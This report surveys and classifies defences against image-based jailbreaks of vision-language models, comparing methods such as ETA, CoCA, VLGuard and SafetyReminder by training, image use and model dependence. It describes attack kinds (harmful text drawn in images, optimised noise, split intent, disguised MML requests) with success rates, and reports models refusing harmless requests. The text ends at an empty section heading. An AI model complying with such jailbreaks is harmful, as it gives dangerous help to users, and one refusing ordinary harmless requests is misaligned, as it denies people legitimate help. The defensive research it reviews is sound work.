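# Training-free, image-aware and model-specific safety defences for vision-language models: classification and deployment trade-offs

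## How vision-language models read images, and why images weaken refusals

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read scanned documents and ask questions about pictures. Developers usually make one by joining an image-processing network to a large language model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input designed to get a harmful answer despite that training. Images can make jailbreaks easier, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in text will often answer it when it comes with a picture. Researchers have proposed many defences, which differ in whether they need training, use the image and carry over from one model to another. Each of these choices has drawbacks for whoever runs the model.

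### From a photograph to the first word of an answer

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a kitchen table and asks LLaVA-1.5 what is on it. LLaVA-1.5 is an open model from 2023 that many studies in this field test. It consists of a vision encoder, a connector and a language decoder.

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model processes a photograph. The software crops the photograph to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches in a 24 by 24 grid. A vision encoder called CLIP then turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. CLIP was trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors, so each patch's vector already contains a good deal of information about what the patch shows.

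The decoder takes vectors of the kind it uses for words, so the connector must first convert CLIP's vectors into that form. In LLaVA-1.5, the connector is a small two-layer network that outputs 576 visual tokens. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) places these tokens between the system prompt and the user's question in the decoder's input. If the user asks "What is on the table?" about a photograph, the decoder receives the photograph as 576 tokens, followed by the question. Neo and colleagues point out that a newly produced visual token does not correspond to any word in the vocabulary.

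The decoder of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 is a language model called Vicuna-7B, with 32 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). At every layer it holds one vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, visual or textual. That vector is the token's hidden state. A layer never replaces it, but adds to it:

hidden state after layer *l* = hidden state after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

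The attention output carries information from other tokens, while the feed-forward output is computed from the token's own position. Both are added to the token's hidden state, and this running sum is called the residual stream. A token can't attend to later tokens, so only the last input token's hidden state can draw on the whole photograph and question. After the final layer, the decoder converts that hidden state into a probability for every word in its vocabulary and picks one, say "A". It appends the word to the input and runs again to pick the next one ("A wooden bowl...").

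The model produces a refusal in the same way. If the request is harmful and the model's safety training works, the most likely first word is something like "Sorry" or "I". The model predicts that word from the hidden state of the last input token, which is why much of the research focuses on that state.

LLaVA places visual tokens in the text sequence, but not every model does. Flamingo-style models instead add cross-attention layers, through which the decoder uses image features at several depths. Other developers train one model on images and text together from the start. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B among these natively multimodal models.

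When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own hardware and read or change its hidden states. When the developer offers only an interface, users send in text and images and get text back. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* that closed frontier models do not expose hidden states.

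### Why refusals learned on text can fail on images

The language model learned to refuse from text, before it received any visual tokens. Later training mostly teaches it to process images. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the first stage for LLaVA, in which the encoder and the language model stay frozen while the connector learns from captioned images to produce vectors the language model can use. A second stage trains the connector and the language model on conversations about images.

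In LLaVA, images cannot weaken refusals mainly because the model forgets how to refuse during this second stage, since the finished model still refuses well when the input is text. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) does list such forgetting as a cause, one that gets worse as the tuning changes more parameters.

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues paired each of 1,110 harmful questions with a harmless image that the question did not need. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.91% of the questions in text alone and to 61.53% with the image attached. With a blank image, the rate was still 56.87%, so the picture's content accounted for very little of the increase. The gap was smaller on a second set, of jailbreak prompts collected largely from the internet, where the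 rate was 12.73% in text alone and 21.52% with an image. They also plotted the last token's hidden states and found that text inputs fell in one region and inputs with any image, blank or not, fell in another. Their explanation is that refusal training took effect in the text region, and an image moves the input out of it.

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, trained simple classifiers to tell safe requests from unsafe ones by the model's hidden state. On text inputs, with a caption in place of the image, the classifiers were right about 90% of the time in the middle layers. Classifiers trained and tested on inputs with images were right about 65% of the time. When applied to image inputs, the text-trained classifiers labelled about 70% of the unsafe requests "safe". On this account, the image pushes the hidden state towards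 those of harmless requests, so it no longer triggers a refusal.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. They object that such experiments remove the harmful words from the question and convey the harm only through the image, so the vaguer wording could explain the results. When they kept the harmful wording in the text and added images, harmless, refused and jailbroken inputs formed three groups that a simple classifier could separate almost perfectly. Many of the jailbroken answers also contained safety warnings. They conclude that the model detects the harm but still does not refuse. The warnings are suggestive, though the keyword search that found them may have caught some stock phrases. Both sides accept that the image shifts the model's hidden state, but they disagree about which part of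 that shift a defence should remove.

Adding an image can also make a model refuse more often. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that only sound risky. They tested 17 open models in 22 settings (some models have a reasoning mode that can be on or off). The blank image clearly changed the willingness to refuse in 17 settings, making models stricter in 10 and looser in 7. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0% of the harmless requests without the image and 74.1% with it.

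The effect of the blank image differed even between versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. In a version trained with image-safety examples mixed in, refusals of harmful requests rose from 87.2% to 95.4% with the blank image; in another version, they fell from 61.8% to 29.3%. The two versions share an architecture, so architecture alone cannot determine whether refusals rise or fall, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain what does. Images therefore weaken refusals in some models, including those on which researchers built the early defences, but not in others.

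They also found evidence that the image affects refusals through the tokens that come after it. In most of their settings, the image came after the request. Tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so the image could not have changed the request's hidden states, yet refusal rates still changed. In one model, MiMo-VL-7B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 93.9% to 67.9% with the image and rose to 96.0% when the researchers blocked later tokens from attending to the image.

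This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' conclusion, based on ten models, that refusal depends primarily on the text. They searched for individual neurons (single numbers inside a layer) that drive refusal, and found about 88 per model using harmful text. Silencing these cut refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. The same search with harmful images found at most nine neurons per model, and silencing those had no systematic effect. The natively multimodal models showed the same imbalance, which is good evidence that refusal still depends mainly on parts of the model that respond to text.

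Zhang and colleagues call the conclusion about text incorrect, but the behavioural data conflict less than that suggests. For Qwen3-VL-8B, both teams found that the model refused about 97% of harmful requests in text and 98.5% with a blank image. The rate in text was already so high that adding an image could hardly raise it. Only the later study made this comparison on harmless requests, where the model's refusal rate rose from 50.3% in text to 77.6% with a blank image.

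### Kinds of image attack, and four test sets

A blank image is the weakest attack, and researchers usually sort the stronger ones into four kinds. In the first, the harmful request appears as text drawn in the image, so it reaches the decoder as visual tokens. In the second, a harmful picture accompanies a question too vague to raise concern on its own. The third uses optimised noise, which consists of small pixel changes computed to push the model towards answering. The fourth splits the intent between image and text, so that each is harmless alone but the combination is harmful. Every unsafe test case in *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) is built this way.

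Four test sets recur in the evaluation of defences:

- FigStep has 500 harmful requests on ten topics, drawn as text in images.
- HADES has 750 harmful image-text pairs in five scenarios.
- MM-SafetyBench, by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, each with three images: a generated picture, the key phrase drawn as text, and the two combined.
- JailBreakV, by Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), has 28,000 cases, of which 8,000 are image attacks and 20,000 are text jailbreaks with some image attached.

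Scores on JailBreakV and MM-SafetyBench need careful interpretation. Luo and colleagues found that their text jailbreaks worked whether the accompanying image was blank, noise or a photograph, so a good score on JailBreakV mostly shows that a defence can stop text attacks. MM-SafetyBench counts requests for legal, financial and health advice as attacks, and LLaVA-1.5-7B already answered 79% to 92% of those without any image. The averages therefore hide how much images weaken refusals in the illegal-activity scenario, where attacks succeeded 5% of the time with text alone, 23% with a generated picture and 79% with the key phrase written in the image.

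Newer models have changed that ranking. Li and colleagues paired each image with the same neutral question, and all ten models they tested refused harmful text drawn as an image more often than harmful pictures. Refusal rates ranged from 61% to 100% for the text and from 10% to 93% for the pictures. This is probably because a model that reads text in images well handles it much like typed text, so the refusals it learned from text still apply.

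### What the studies measure

In a hypothetical test, a model receives 100 harmful prompts with jailbreak images and 100 harmless questions about ordinary images, first without a defence and then with one.

| | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts: refused | 20 | 60 |
| Harmful prompts: harmful answer | 70 | 32 |
| Harmful prompts: neither (evasive or useless) | 10 | 8 |
| Harmless prompts: correct answer | 80 | 77 |
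| Harmless prompts: refused | 2 | 7 |
| Harmless prompts: wrong answer | 18 | 16 |

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and here it falls from 70% to 32%. Refusal recovery is the rise in the refusal rate on jailbreak images when the defence is turned on, here 40 percentage points. This rise does not exactly match the fall in attack success because some answers are neither refusals nor harmful. Utility loss is the fall in accuracy on ordinary image questions, here 3 percentage points. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that are refused, and it rises from 2% to 7%. Utility loss can understate this increase because the model would have got some of the five additional refused questions wrong even without the defence.

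All of these numbers except accuracy depend on who or what scores the answers. Yin and colleagues tested defences on five models and counted refusals by looking for stock phrases at the start of each answer. By that count, the undefended models refused 11% to 32% of prompts with jailbreak images. When a language model judged the answers instead, the range was 81% to 95%, and one defence's average refusal recovery fell from 41 points to 8.

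The measured drop in refusals also depends on how the prompts were chosen. In the same study, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 100% of the harmful prompts as text and 15.9% with an image, but the text figure is 100% because the researchers kept only prompts that the model had refused as text.

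## Three questions that classify a defence

Defences against image jailbreaks range from a single sentence added to the prompt to a full round of retraining. Someone who has to run a defence can classify the options by asking three questions, which are whether the defence needs training, whether it uses the image and whether it is tied to one model. Researchers use the terms "training-free", "image-aware" and "model-specific" loosely enough that the same method can get different answers in different papers, so each question needs a test.

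### A test for each question

A defence is training-free if it was built without using gradient descent to change the numbers in the protected model or in any part the defence adds to it. The model's original training does not count. Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network. Software measures the network's error on some examples, works out how each number contributed to it, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. Many defences also need calibration, in which someone runs the model on example prompts and computes a vector or a threshold from the results. Calibration is not training, because the model's own numbers stay the same.

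The list has to include the added parts because researchers often leave them out. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls a defence training-free if it leaves the protected model's parameters unchanged. This definition covers MLLM-Protector, which Ye and colleagues describe as two fine-tuned language models, one to detect harmful answers and one to rewrite them. It also covers IMMUNE, which uses a learned reward model to favour safer words while the protected model generates its answer. Neither method changes the protected model, but both required people to collect data and train the added parts.

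It is harder to judge whether a defence is training-free when it relies on a model that someone else trained. *SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) is a borderline case. It uses an existing model, such as GPT-5-mini, to sort each request into one of 45 categories, and then adds rules for that category to the prompt. SHIELD involves no new training, but it can't run without that classifier.

A defence is image-aware if it uses the image at run time or if its makers used images to calibrate or train it. It uses the image at run time if swapping the picture would change what the defence does while all the text stays the same, including any answer the model has already written. The text must stay fixed because a new picture usually leads the model to a different answer. Otherwise, ShieldLM, a classifier that reads the model's answer and never receives the picture, would count as image-aware,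 and so would every other filter on answers.

A defence is model-specific if what it stores came from one model and does not work on another without being recomputed. The stored item could be a prompt, a vector, a threshold, a set of weights or a guard model (a separate trained model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe). Sometimes the item is the wrong size for the other model. Each hidden state in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 4,096 numbers and each one in Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 3,584, so a vector made for one cannot be subtracted from a hidden state of the other.

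This test applies to the stored item, not the recipe that produced it. Anyone can repeat a fine-tuning recipe on a new model, but the weights it produced for the old model are no use there. If a repeatable recipe were enough, hardly any defence would count as model-specific.

A defence can also be applicable to many models without helping all of them. Across five test sets, Ren and colleagues found that SHIELD cut the jailbreak success rate for LLaVA-1.6 from 71% to 52%, while the rate for Qwen2-2B rose from 57% to 60%. SHIELD uses nothing derived from either model, so it is not model-specific, but an operator would still have to check that it works on their own model.

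Some defences have parts that would get different answers to these questions. BlueSuffix, as Ye and colleagues describe it, cleans the image with a diffusion model, rewrites the text with a language model, and adds a suffix from a trained generator. It is sensible to call a defence training-free only if all its parts are, and image-aware or model-specific if any part is. BlueSuffix is therefore image-aware and not training-free, even though its text rewriter doesn't use the image.

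### The labels in the audit

The three labels come from the audit by Yin and colleagues, who compared five candidate defences on the same models and prompts. Four subtract a vector from the model's hidden states, and the fifth adds an instruction to the prompt.

| Candidate | What it subtracts or adds | Training-free | Image-aware | Model-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-conditioning shift | Subtracts the average change that a benign image causes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
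| "Ignore the image" instruction | Adds a sentence to the prompt | Yes | No | No |
| CMRM-like | Subtracts the average difference between text prompts the model refused and ones it answered | Yes | No | No |
| ShiftDC-like | Subtracts the average shift from jailbreak images minus the average shift from benign ones | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random control | Subtracts a random vector of the same size | Yes | No | No |

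Yin and colleagues spell out the abbreviated column headings but never define them. The training column is still clear, since they computed all the vectors without gradient updates, but the model column is confusing. The CMRM-like and ShiftDC-like vectors come from one model's hidden states, as the image-conditioning shift does, yet only the shift is labelled "model-specific".

The labels in that column don't fit either obvious reading. If they refer to the stored vector, there is no apparent reason to treat the three differently. If they refer to the recipe, all three should say "no", because the audit applied all three recipes to all five models. Yin and colleagues tried moving a vector from one model to another only for the image-conditioning shift, so they have no direct evidence for the other two labels.

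The image column has a smaller problem. To keep the comparison fair, the audit scaled each subtraction to the size of the change that a benign image causes in the same prompt's hidden state. The "no" for the CMRM-like and random vectors is therefore correct for their direction but not for their length, which depends on images.

These labels describe the audit's versions of the methods, which differ from the published ones. Liu and colleagues made the original CMRM vector by comparing hidden states for a text prompt alone with those for the same prompt plus a meaningless image. Their method is calibrated on images, so it is image-aware by the test above. The version with one stored vector may well be model-specific. They also tried a variant that computes a new vector for every request, which probably isn't model-specific because it stores no vector that could fail on another model.

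ShiftDC also differs from the audit's imitation in how it uses images. Zou and colleagues derived their safety direction from text inputs, with captions in place of pictures. At run time, the method compares the hidden state for the picture with the one for its caption and removes the part of the difference that lies along the safety direction. The audit's version has no caption step and derives its vector from two sets of images. Both versions are image-aware, but only the original responds to the particular picture a user sends.

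Yin and colleagues also say they left out CMRM's "contrastive classifier" and ShiftDC's "decomposition optimisation", both of which they call training pipelines. This is hard to reconcile with the original papers, which describe CMRM as needing no additional training and ShiftDC as training-free. Readers therefore can't label a method from its name alone and have to check which version someone ran.

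### The eight combinations

Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations, each with a plausible example. Five of the examples below are among the 15 defences that *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) combines in one test suite. Two come from the audit, and Ye and colleagues describe the last, textual unlearning.

| Training-free | Image-aware | Model-specific | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
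| Yes | Yes | Yes | Image-conditioning shift: a stored vector calibrated on benign images |
| Yes | Yes | No | ECSO: the model checks its own answer and, if it seems harmful, answers again from a caption |
| Yes | No | Yes | CMRM-like direction: calibrated on text prompts the model refused or answered |
| Yes | No | No | AdaShield-S: safety instructions added to the prompt |
| No | Yes | Yes | VLGuard: fine-tunes the model on safe and unsafe image-text examples |
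| No | Yes | No | LlavaGuard: a separate trained model that screens images |
| No | No | Yes | Textual unlearning: retrains only the language decoder, using only text |
| No | No | No | ShieldLM: a separate trained classifier that reads only the answer |

The classification of the CMRM-like direction is the least certain. This report counts it as model-specific because it comes from one model's hidden states, but this contradicts the audit's label. If such a direction also worked on other models, it would be classified with AdaShield-S, and its current row would need a new example.

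Textual unlearning retrains the decoder on text alone, but it should affect image requests as well as text requests because the decoder handles both. Ye and colleagues report that unlearning on text alone worked better than unlearning on text and images together. Image-aware defences are therefore not always better, even against attacks that come through the image.

VLGuard's stored item and its recipe are easy to confuse because the name also refers to a set of training examples. A developer can fine-tune any open-weight model on those examples, but the protection comes from the resulting weights, which are specific to that model.

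### How other researchers sort defences

Ye and colleagues sort defences by when they act. Training-phase defences change the model before release, and inference-phase defences work while it is answering. They also sort inference-phase defences by the access to the model that each one needs. White-box access includes the model's parameters, architecture and gradients, while black-box access covers only inputs and outputs.

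The inference-phase group includes both defences that need training and defences that don't. MLLM-Protector is in this group, despite its two fine-tuned models, because those models run after the protected model has answered. The scheme also doesn't classify defences by how they use the image. AdaShield and CIDER are both black-box defences that act on the input, but AdaShield adds safety text to the prompt, while CIDER removes noise from the image and checks how the image's distance from the request changes.

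A defence can need white-box access without being model-specific. CoCA compares the model's word scores with and without a safety instruction and uses the difference to adjust the model's answer. Ye and colleagues label it white-box because it needs those scores, but only the instruction has to be carried over to a new model.

The access label does distinguish some defences that the three questions group together. CoCA and ECSO get the same three answers: both are training-free, both respond to the picture at run time, and neither stores anything made from one model. But ECSO needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it can protect a model behind a closed interface. CoCA can do so only if the interface provides the word scores.

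Jia and colleagues instead divide defences into off-model ones, which filter or change the model's inputs or outputs, and on-model ones, which act inside it. This division is useful for someone using a closed model, who can only consider off-model defences. It is less useful for estimating the resources a defence needs, because both groups mix methods that require training with methods that don't. The on-model group includes VLGuard, which needs fine-tuning, and CoCA, which needs none. The off-model group includes both the AdaShield-S prompt and trained guard models.

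The off-model label is also a poor guide to how well a defence works. Jia and colleagues tested 13 off-model defences on GPT-4o against attacks including MML, which disguises the harmful request and has the model decode it. MML succeeded 56.6% of the time without a defence, 56.3% with LlavaGuard, 27.5% with ECSO and 0.3% with MLLM-Protector. They tested the on-model defences on LLaVA-1.5, where MML succeeded less than 1% of the time even without a defence, so the results can't show which group is better against it.

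Another weakness of sorting by position is that many defences act in several places. ETA uses CLIP to score the safety of the image and a reward model to score the answer. If both scores are bad, it adds a safety prefix, generates several answers and picks the best. Ye and colleagues classify it as a multi-stage defence, while the survey by Li and colleagues places it among interventions in the model's internal layers. Ren and colleagues list it twice, as input purification and as output suppression. The three questions give more consistent answers. ETA responds to the image, and its main parts do not come from the protected model. Only the training question is difficult, because ETA, like SHIELD, borrows trained parts.

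Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, come closest to the training question. They separate training-time defences, test-time adaptation and training-free defences by when the defence acts and whether parameters change. Test-time adaptation is a useful category because its two examples, R-TPT and TAPT, are inference-time defences that still involve training: they tune learnable prompts while the model is in use. Ye and colleagues' two phases would group them with fixed prompts.

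However, Fu and Zhang write mainly about CLIP as an image classifier, and the attacks they consider are tiny pixel changes that make it choose the wrong label. On Food101, a set of food photographs, such an attack cut CLIP's accuracy from 83.9% to 0.7%. A defence succeeds in this setting if the classifier names the right dish again, so refusals are irrelevant.

All four of Fu and Zhang's training-free examples alter the image or the vectors computed from it. That makes sense for pixel attacks, but it means their categories don't help separate image-aware defences from the rest and have no obvious place for a guard model that reads answers. One of the four, TTC, also shows why "no parameters change" can be too simple a test. It adds a counter-perturbation to each incoming image, and Fu and Zhang list the test image as what it optimises. The model stays fixed, but every request involves some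 optimisation.

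## What counts as training-free

The gradient-descent test gives a yes or a no, but two defences with the same answer can take very different amounts of work. Adding a sentence to the prompt takes no preparation at all. Running a borrowed safety model beside the protected one takes no training either, but only because someone else has already done it. It is more useful to treat training as a scale. From least to most, a defence may need:

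1. only a fixed instruction
2. calibration from forward passes
3. a trained part borrowed from elsewhere
4. a new small part, trained while the protected model stays frozen
5. changes to the protected model's own weights

Fixed instructions and calibration are fully training-free. Borrowed parts, the case SHIELD raised, are borderline, and the last two degrees are not training-free.

### Fixed instructions and calibration

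The simplest defence is an instruction telling the model how to behave. Gao, Pi and colleagues (2024), in *CoCA*, instructed LLaVA-1.5-7B to answer harmlessly and not to help with illegal activities, then tested it on MM-SafetyBench. When the image showed the key phrase as text, the success rate of attacks in the illegal-activity scenario fell from 52.5% to 36.0%. When the image combined the phrase with a picture, the rate fell only from 71.1% to 65.9%, and in the fraud scenario it rose slightly.

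A prompt of this kind worked better on GPT-4o, where Jia and colleagues used AdaShield-S to cut FigStep's success rate from 9.7% to 1.3%. MML still succeeded 37.9% of the time.

The same instruction can have opposite effects on two test sets. In tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026, *MMALIGNER*), Self-Reminder, which adds a reminder to answer responsibly, raised Llama-3.2-11B-Vision's refusal rate from 61.3% to 94.5% on MM-SafetyBench but lowered it from 67.9% to 34.2% on VLGuard's harmful test prompts. A guard model still rated 98% of the answers to the VLGuard prompts harmless, so most of the lost refusals did not become harmful answers.

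Calibrating a defence takes some work but doesn't require computing gradients. Zhang and colleagues calibrated theirs on 20 harmless inputs. They shifted each input's hidden state along a direction associated with refusal and searched for the smallest shift that made the model refuse. They used the median of these shifts as the model's refusal boundary. Defences that subtract a stored direction from the hidden states need similar preparation.

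The full version of AdaShield uses a second language model to spot harmful answers and repeatedly rewrite the safety prompt, producing a pool of prompts. *ETA* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024) calls this an additional training phase. The process requires example attacks and many runs, but it changes the wording of prompts rather than a network's weights, so by the gradient test it is closer to calibration than to training.

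### CoCA, a borderline case

Gao and colleagues' own method, CoCA, amplifies the effect of a safety instruction. Before each new word, the model scores every word in its vocabulary twice, once with the instruction in the prompt and once without it. CoCA then combines the two:

adjusted score = score with instruction + α × (score with instruction − score without it)

Suppose the model is choosing between "Sure" and "Sorry" as the first word of its answer to a harmful request. Their scores are 5 and 3 without the instruction, and 4.5 and 4 with it. The instruction narrows the gap, but "Sure" still scores higher. If α is 4, the adjusted score for "Sure" is 4.5 + 4 × (4.5 − 5) = 2.5, and for "Sorry" it is 4 + 4 × (4 − 3) = 8, so the model refuses. On a harmless question, the instruction should barely change the scores, so CoCA has little to amplify.

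CoCA trains nothing and stores only the instruction and α, which Gao and colleagues set to 4 in their main experiments. It therefore passes the gradient test as easily as a fixed instruction does. It is a borderline case because its operator must be able to read and change the word scores, not just write a prompt.

In the illegal-activity scenario, when the image showed the phrase as text, CoCA cut the attack success rate from 36.0% with the instruction alone to 17.5%. With the combined images, the rate fell only from 65.9% to 62.8%. The results also depended heavily on the instruction's wording. When the instruction listed examples such as drug trafficking and hacking, attacks using the text images succeeded 41.2% of the time with the instruction alone and 54.6% with CoCA, which was worse than no defence. CoCA amplifies whatever effect the instruction has on the scores, including unintended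 ones.

### Borrowed parts: ETA and GuardAlign

ETA stands for "Evaluating Then Aligning", and it works in four steps:

1. CLIP compares the image with a text that lists common kinds of unsafe content. If the similarity is 0.16 or higher, ETA flags the image.
2. The protected model answers as usual, and a reward model scores the answer. Reward models learn from examples of which answers people prefer. ETA flags any answer that scores 0.06 or lower.
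3. Unless ETA has flagged both the image and the answer, the user gets the original answer.
4. If it has flagged both, ETA starts a new answer with a prefix such as "As an AI assistant,". The model then writes five candidates for the next sentence, ETA keeps the one with the best score, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

The score for sentence number *i* has two parts:

sentence score = reward score of the answer so far + (1/*i*) × CLIP similarity between the sentence and the image

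The CLIP part favours sentences that relate to the picture, so the user gets more than a stock refusal. ETA leaves this part out for the first sentence, where safety matters most.

Ding and colleagues added the search because, with only the prefix, the model would often begin to refuse and then continue with "However" and the harmful content. They tested both steps on harmful questions from SPA-VL, a collection of image-question pairs. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 46.0% of the questions without a defence, 30.9% with the prefix alone, 32.1% with the search alone and 17.0% with both.

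Requiring two flags protects ordinary use. On VQAv2, a set of everyday image questions, accuracy was 78.51% both with and without ETA. But if someone attaches a harmless photograph to a harmful request, CLIP should not flag the image, and the original answer goes out however badly the reward model scores it. This gap is serious because Liu and colleagues found that harmless images are enough to weaken LLaVA's refusals. Ding and colleagues tested other ways of combining the flags and judged that requiring both gave the best balance of safety and usefulness.

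ETA's operator trains nothing, but the defence uses a reward model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, that its makers had to train. The reward model has about eight billion parameters, more than LLaVA-1.5-7B. "Training-free with borrowed parts" is a fairer label because it makes clear that the defence can only be as good as the borrowed models.

*GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that one of those models, CLIP, gives overlapping scores to safe and unsafe images on SPA-VL, because a score for the whole image also reflects the background. A knife in the corner of a busy kitchen may barely affect the score. GuardAlign therefore divides the image into patches and uses CLIP to compare each one with several phrasings of each unsafe category.

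To combine these comparisons, it uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to move material from one set of places to another. Here the patches are the starting places and the phrasings are the destinations. Moving material between a patch and a phrasing costs little if CLIP gives them similar vectors:

cost = 1 − cosine similarity

GuardAlign adds up the costs that the minimum-cost plan assigns to each patch. If a patch's total is 0.42 or less, GuardAlign treats the patch as unsafe and blanks it out.

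GuardAlign also adds a safety prefix, as ETA does. Zhu and colleagues observed that the model's attention to the prefix fades in deeper layers, which may explain why refusals continue with "However". In the middle layers, GuardAlign therefore increases attention from the request's tokens to the prefix. This changes the protected model's internal calculations, whereas ETA only requires the model to continue a partly written answer.

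With GuardAlign, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 10.3% of the SPA-VL questions, compared with 17.0% with ETA. On FigStep the rates were 3.4% and 7.8%. Most of the gain seems to come from blanking out patches, since the attention change alone left 32.1% of the SPA-VL answers unsafe. Zhu and colleagues probably took ETA's figures from the earlier paper, because they match to the last digit even though ETA samples its candidate sentences at random. If so, the comparison is fair only if both teams used the same settings and judge.

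### New parts on a frozen model

Developers can also keep the protected model's weights frozen and train a small separate component, commonly a soft prompt. A soft prompt consists of vectors like those that represent the words of an ordinary prompt, but they need not match any word in the model's vocabulary, so gradient descent can adjust them freely. The developer still needs access to the model's weights to calculate how each adjustment would change the answer.

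In *SafetyReminder*, Tang, Xin and colleagues observe that jailbroken answers often end with a warning that the activity is illegal. They found that such safety language is common at the beginning and end of answers but rare in the middle. Their defence inserts a soft prompt partway through the answer to bring the refusal forward.

They first train a detector. They run the model on 256 harmful and 256 harmless text prompts, record the last token's hidden state in the top layer, and fit a simple classifier to the main directions in which those states vary. Next they train the soft prompt on 512 more examples, half of them harmful. Each contains an image, a question, the opening of an answer and the soft prompt. If the question is harmful, the opening comes from a harmful answer and the model should continue with a refusal. If it is harmless, the model should carry on as though nothing had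 been inserted. Gradient descent adjusts the soft prompt to reduce:

total loss = error in the continuation + λ × error in the detector's label

The second term, weighted by λ, pushes the hidden states towards a form the detector can classify correctly. This term alone was not enough, because the hidden states could encode the harm and the model could still fail to refuse.

During generation, the software adds the soft prompt after every few tokens and runs the detector. If the detector's score passes a threshold, the soft prompt stays and steers the model towards a refusal. Otherwise, the software removes it and the answer continues.

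Across six test sets, SafetyReminder cut the average attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 76.1% to 5.0%. Self-Reminder, which uses fixed wording, only cut it to 60.8%. Tang and colleagues tested DRO, an earlier method that also learns a safety prompt but places it with the question. The rate with DRO was 62.0%, no better than with the fixed reminder, so checking the answer while the model writes it probably matters at least as much as learning the prompt.

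The learned part can also go in the image. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DAVSP*, shrink the user's picture and surround it with a border of trained pixels, which they call a visual safety prompt:

new image = shrunken picture in the centre + trained border

The defence puts the same border around every picture. In an image 336 pixels wide, for example, a 30-pixel border would leave 276 pixels for the picture. Training the border starts with finding a direction in the model's hidden states that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Gradient descent then changes the border pixels so that harmful requests move further along this direction and harmless ones move back.

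Earlier methods trained a faint layer of noise and added it to the whole picture, which made the picture harder for the model to interpret. One of them, ESIII, cut LLaVA-1.5-13B's score on MME, a general test of image understanding, from 1,818 to 1,403. DAVSP, which uses a border instead, scored 199 points more than ESIII, which implies a score of about 1,602. The border therefore reduces the model's accuracy, but by less than the noise does.

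### Changing the model's own weights

VLGuard fine-tuning is the standard example of a defence that changes the protected model. The VLGuard data set has 3,000 images with one or more texts each, labelled safe or unsafe. During fine-tuning, the model predicts the desired answer word by word from an image and a request, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to make that answer more likely. The desired answer is a refusal if the pair is unsafe and a helpful reply if it is safe.

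Developers often use LoRA to reduce the resources that training needs. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix as it is and trains two thin matrices, whose product it adds to the original. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a full update changes about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 128 (the width of the thin matrices) trains about 1 million. A defence that uses LoRA is still not training-free, because the model's behaviour changes as a whole.

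A developer can fine-tune a finished model on VLGuard (post-hoc tuning) or mix VLGuard's examples into the model's original training on image conversations (mixed tuning). Ding and colleagues compared LoRA versions of both on LLaVA-1.5-7B. VQAv2 accuracy fell from 78.5% to 76.9% with post-hoc tuning and rose to 79.2% with mixed tuning. On the reasoning part of MME, however, the score fell from 358 to 333 with post-hoc tuning and to 267 with mixed tuning, so a single utility test could have made either version look harmless.

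SafeLLaVA goes further and adds a safety classifier to LLaVA-1.5. The classifier, called the visual guard module, is a small two-layer network that sorts images into safety categories. SafeLLaVA's developers trained it together with the vision encoder, the connector and LoRA matrices in the language decoder, rewarding both correct image labels and suitable answers. The smaller SafeLLaVA model labelled 89.0% of 4,031 test images correctly.

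The training examples come from HoliSafe, a data set that covers five combinations of safe and unsafe images and text. SafeLLaVA's training used 10,215 of these examples and about 10,000 ordinary image conversations, and ran on eight A100 graphics processors. Adding more ordinary conversations made the model less cautious. Without them, attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time and the model refused 1.0% of harmless requests. With 10,000, the figures were 15.4% and 0.3%, and with 15,000 they were 19.2% and 0.1%.

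MMAligner, the defence that Zhang and colleagues calibrated with 20 harmless inputs, trains LoRA matrices towards a narrower goal. Its premise is that the model already has a working refusal boundary from its text training, and that harmful requests with images fall on the wrong side of it. Let *d* be an input's distance past the boundary, so that *d* is negative when the model would not refuse. For harmful image requests, training reduces a weighted sum of two penalties:

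- log(1 + e^(−*d*)), which is large when the request falls short of the boundary
- *d*² when *d* is positive, which discourages pushing the request too far past it

In alternate training steps, a second penalty keeps the hidden states of harmless image requests close to their original values. Without the first penalty, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused only 19.7% of harmful requests. When the second was removed, the models tested still refused 100% of harmful requests, but their scores on MMBench, another general image test, fell.

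### What training buys

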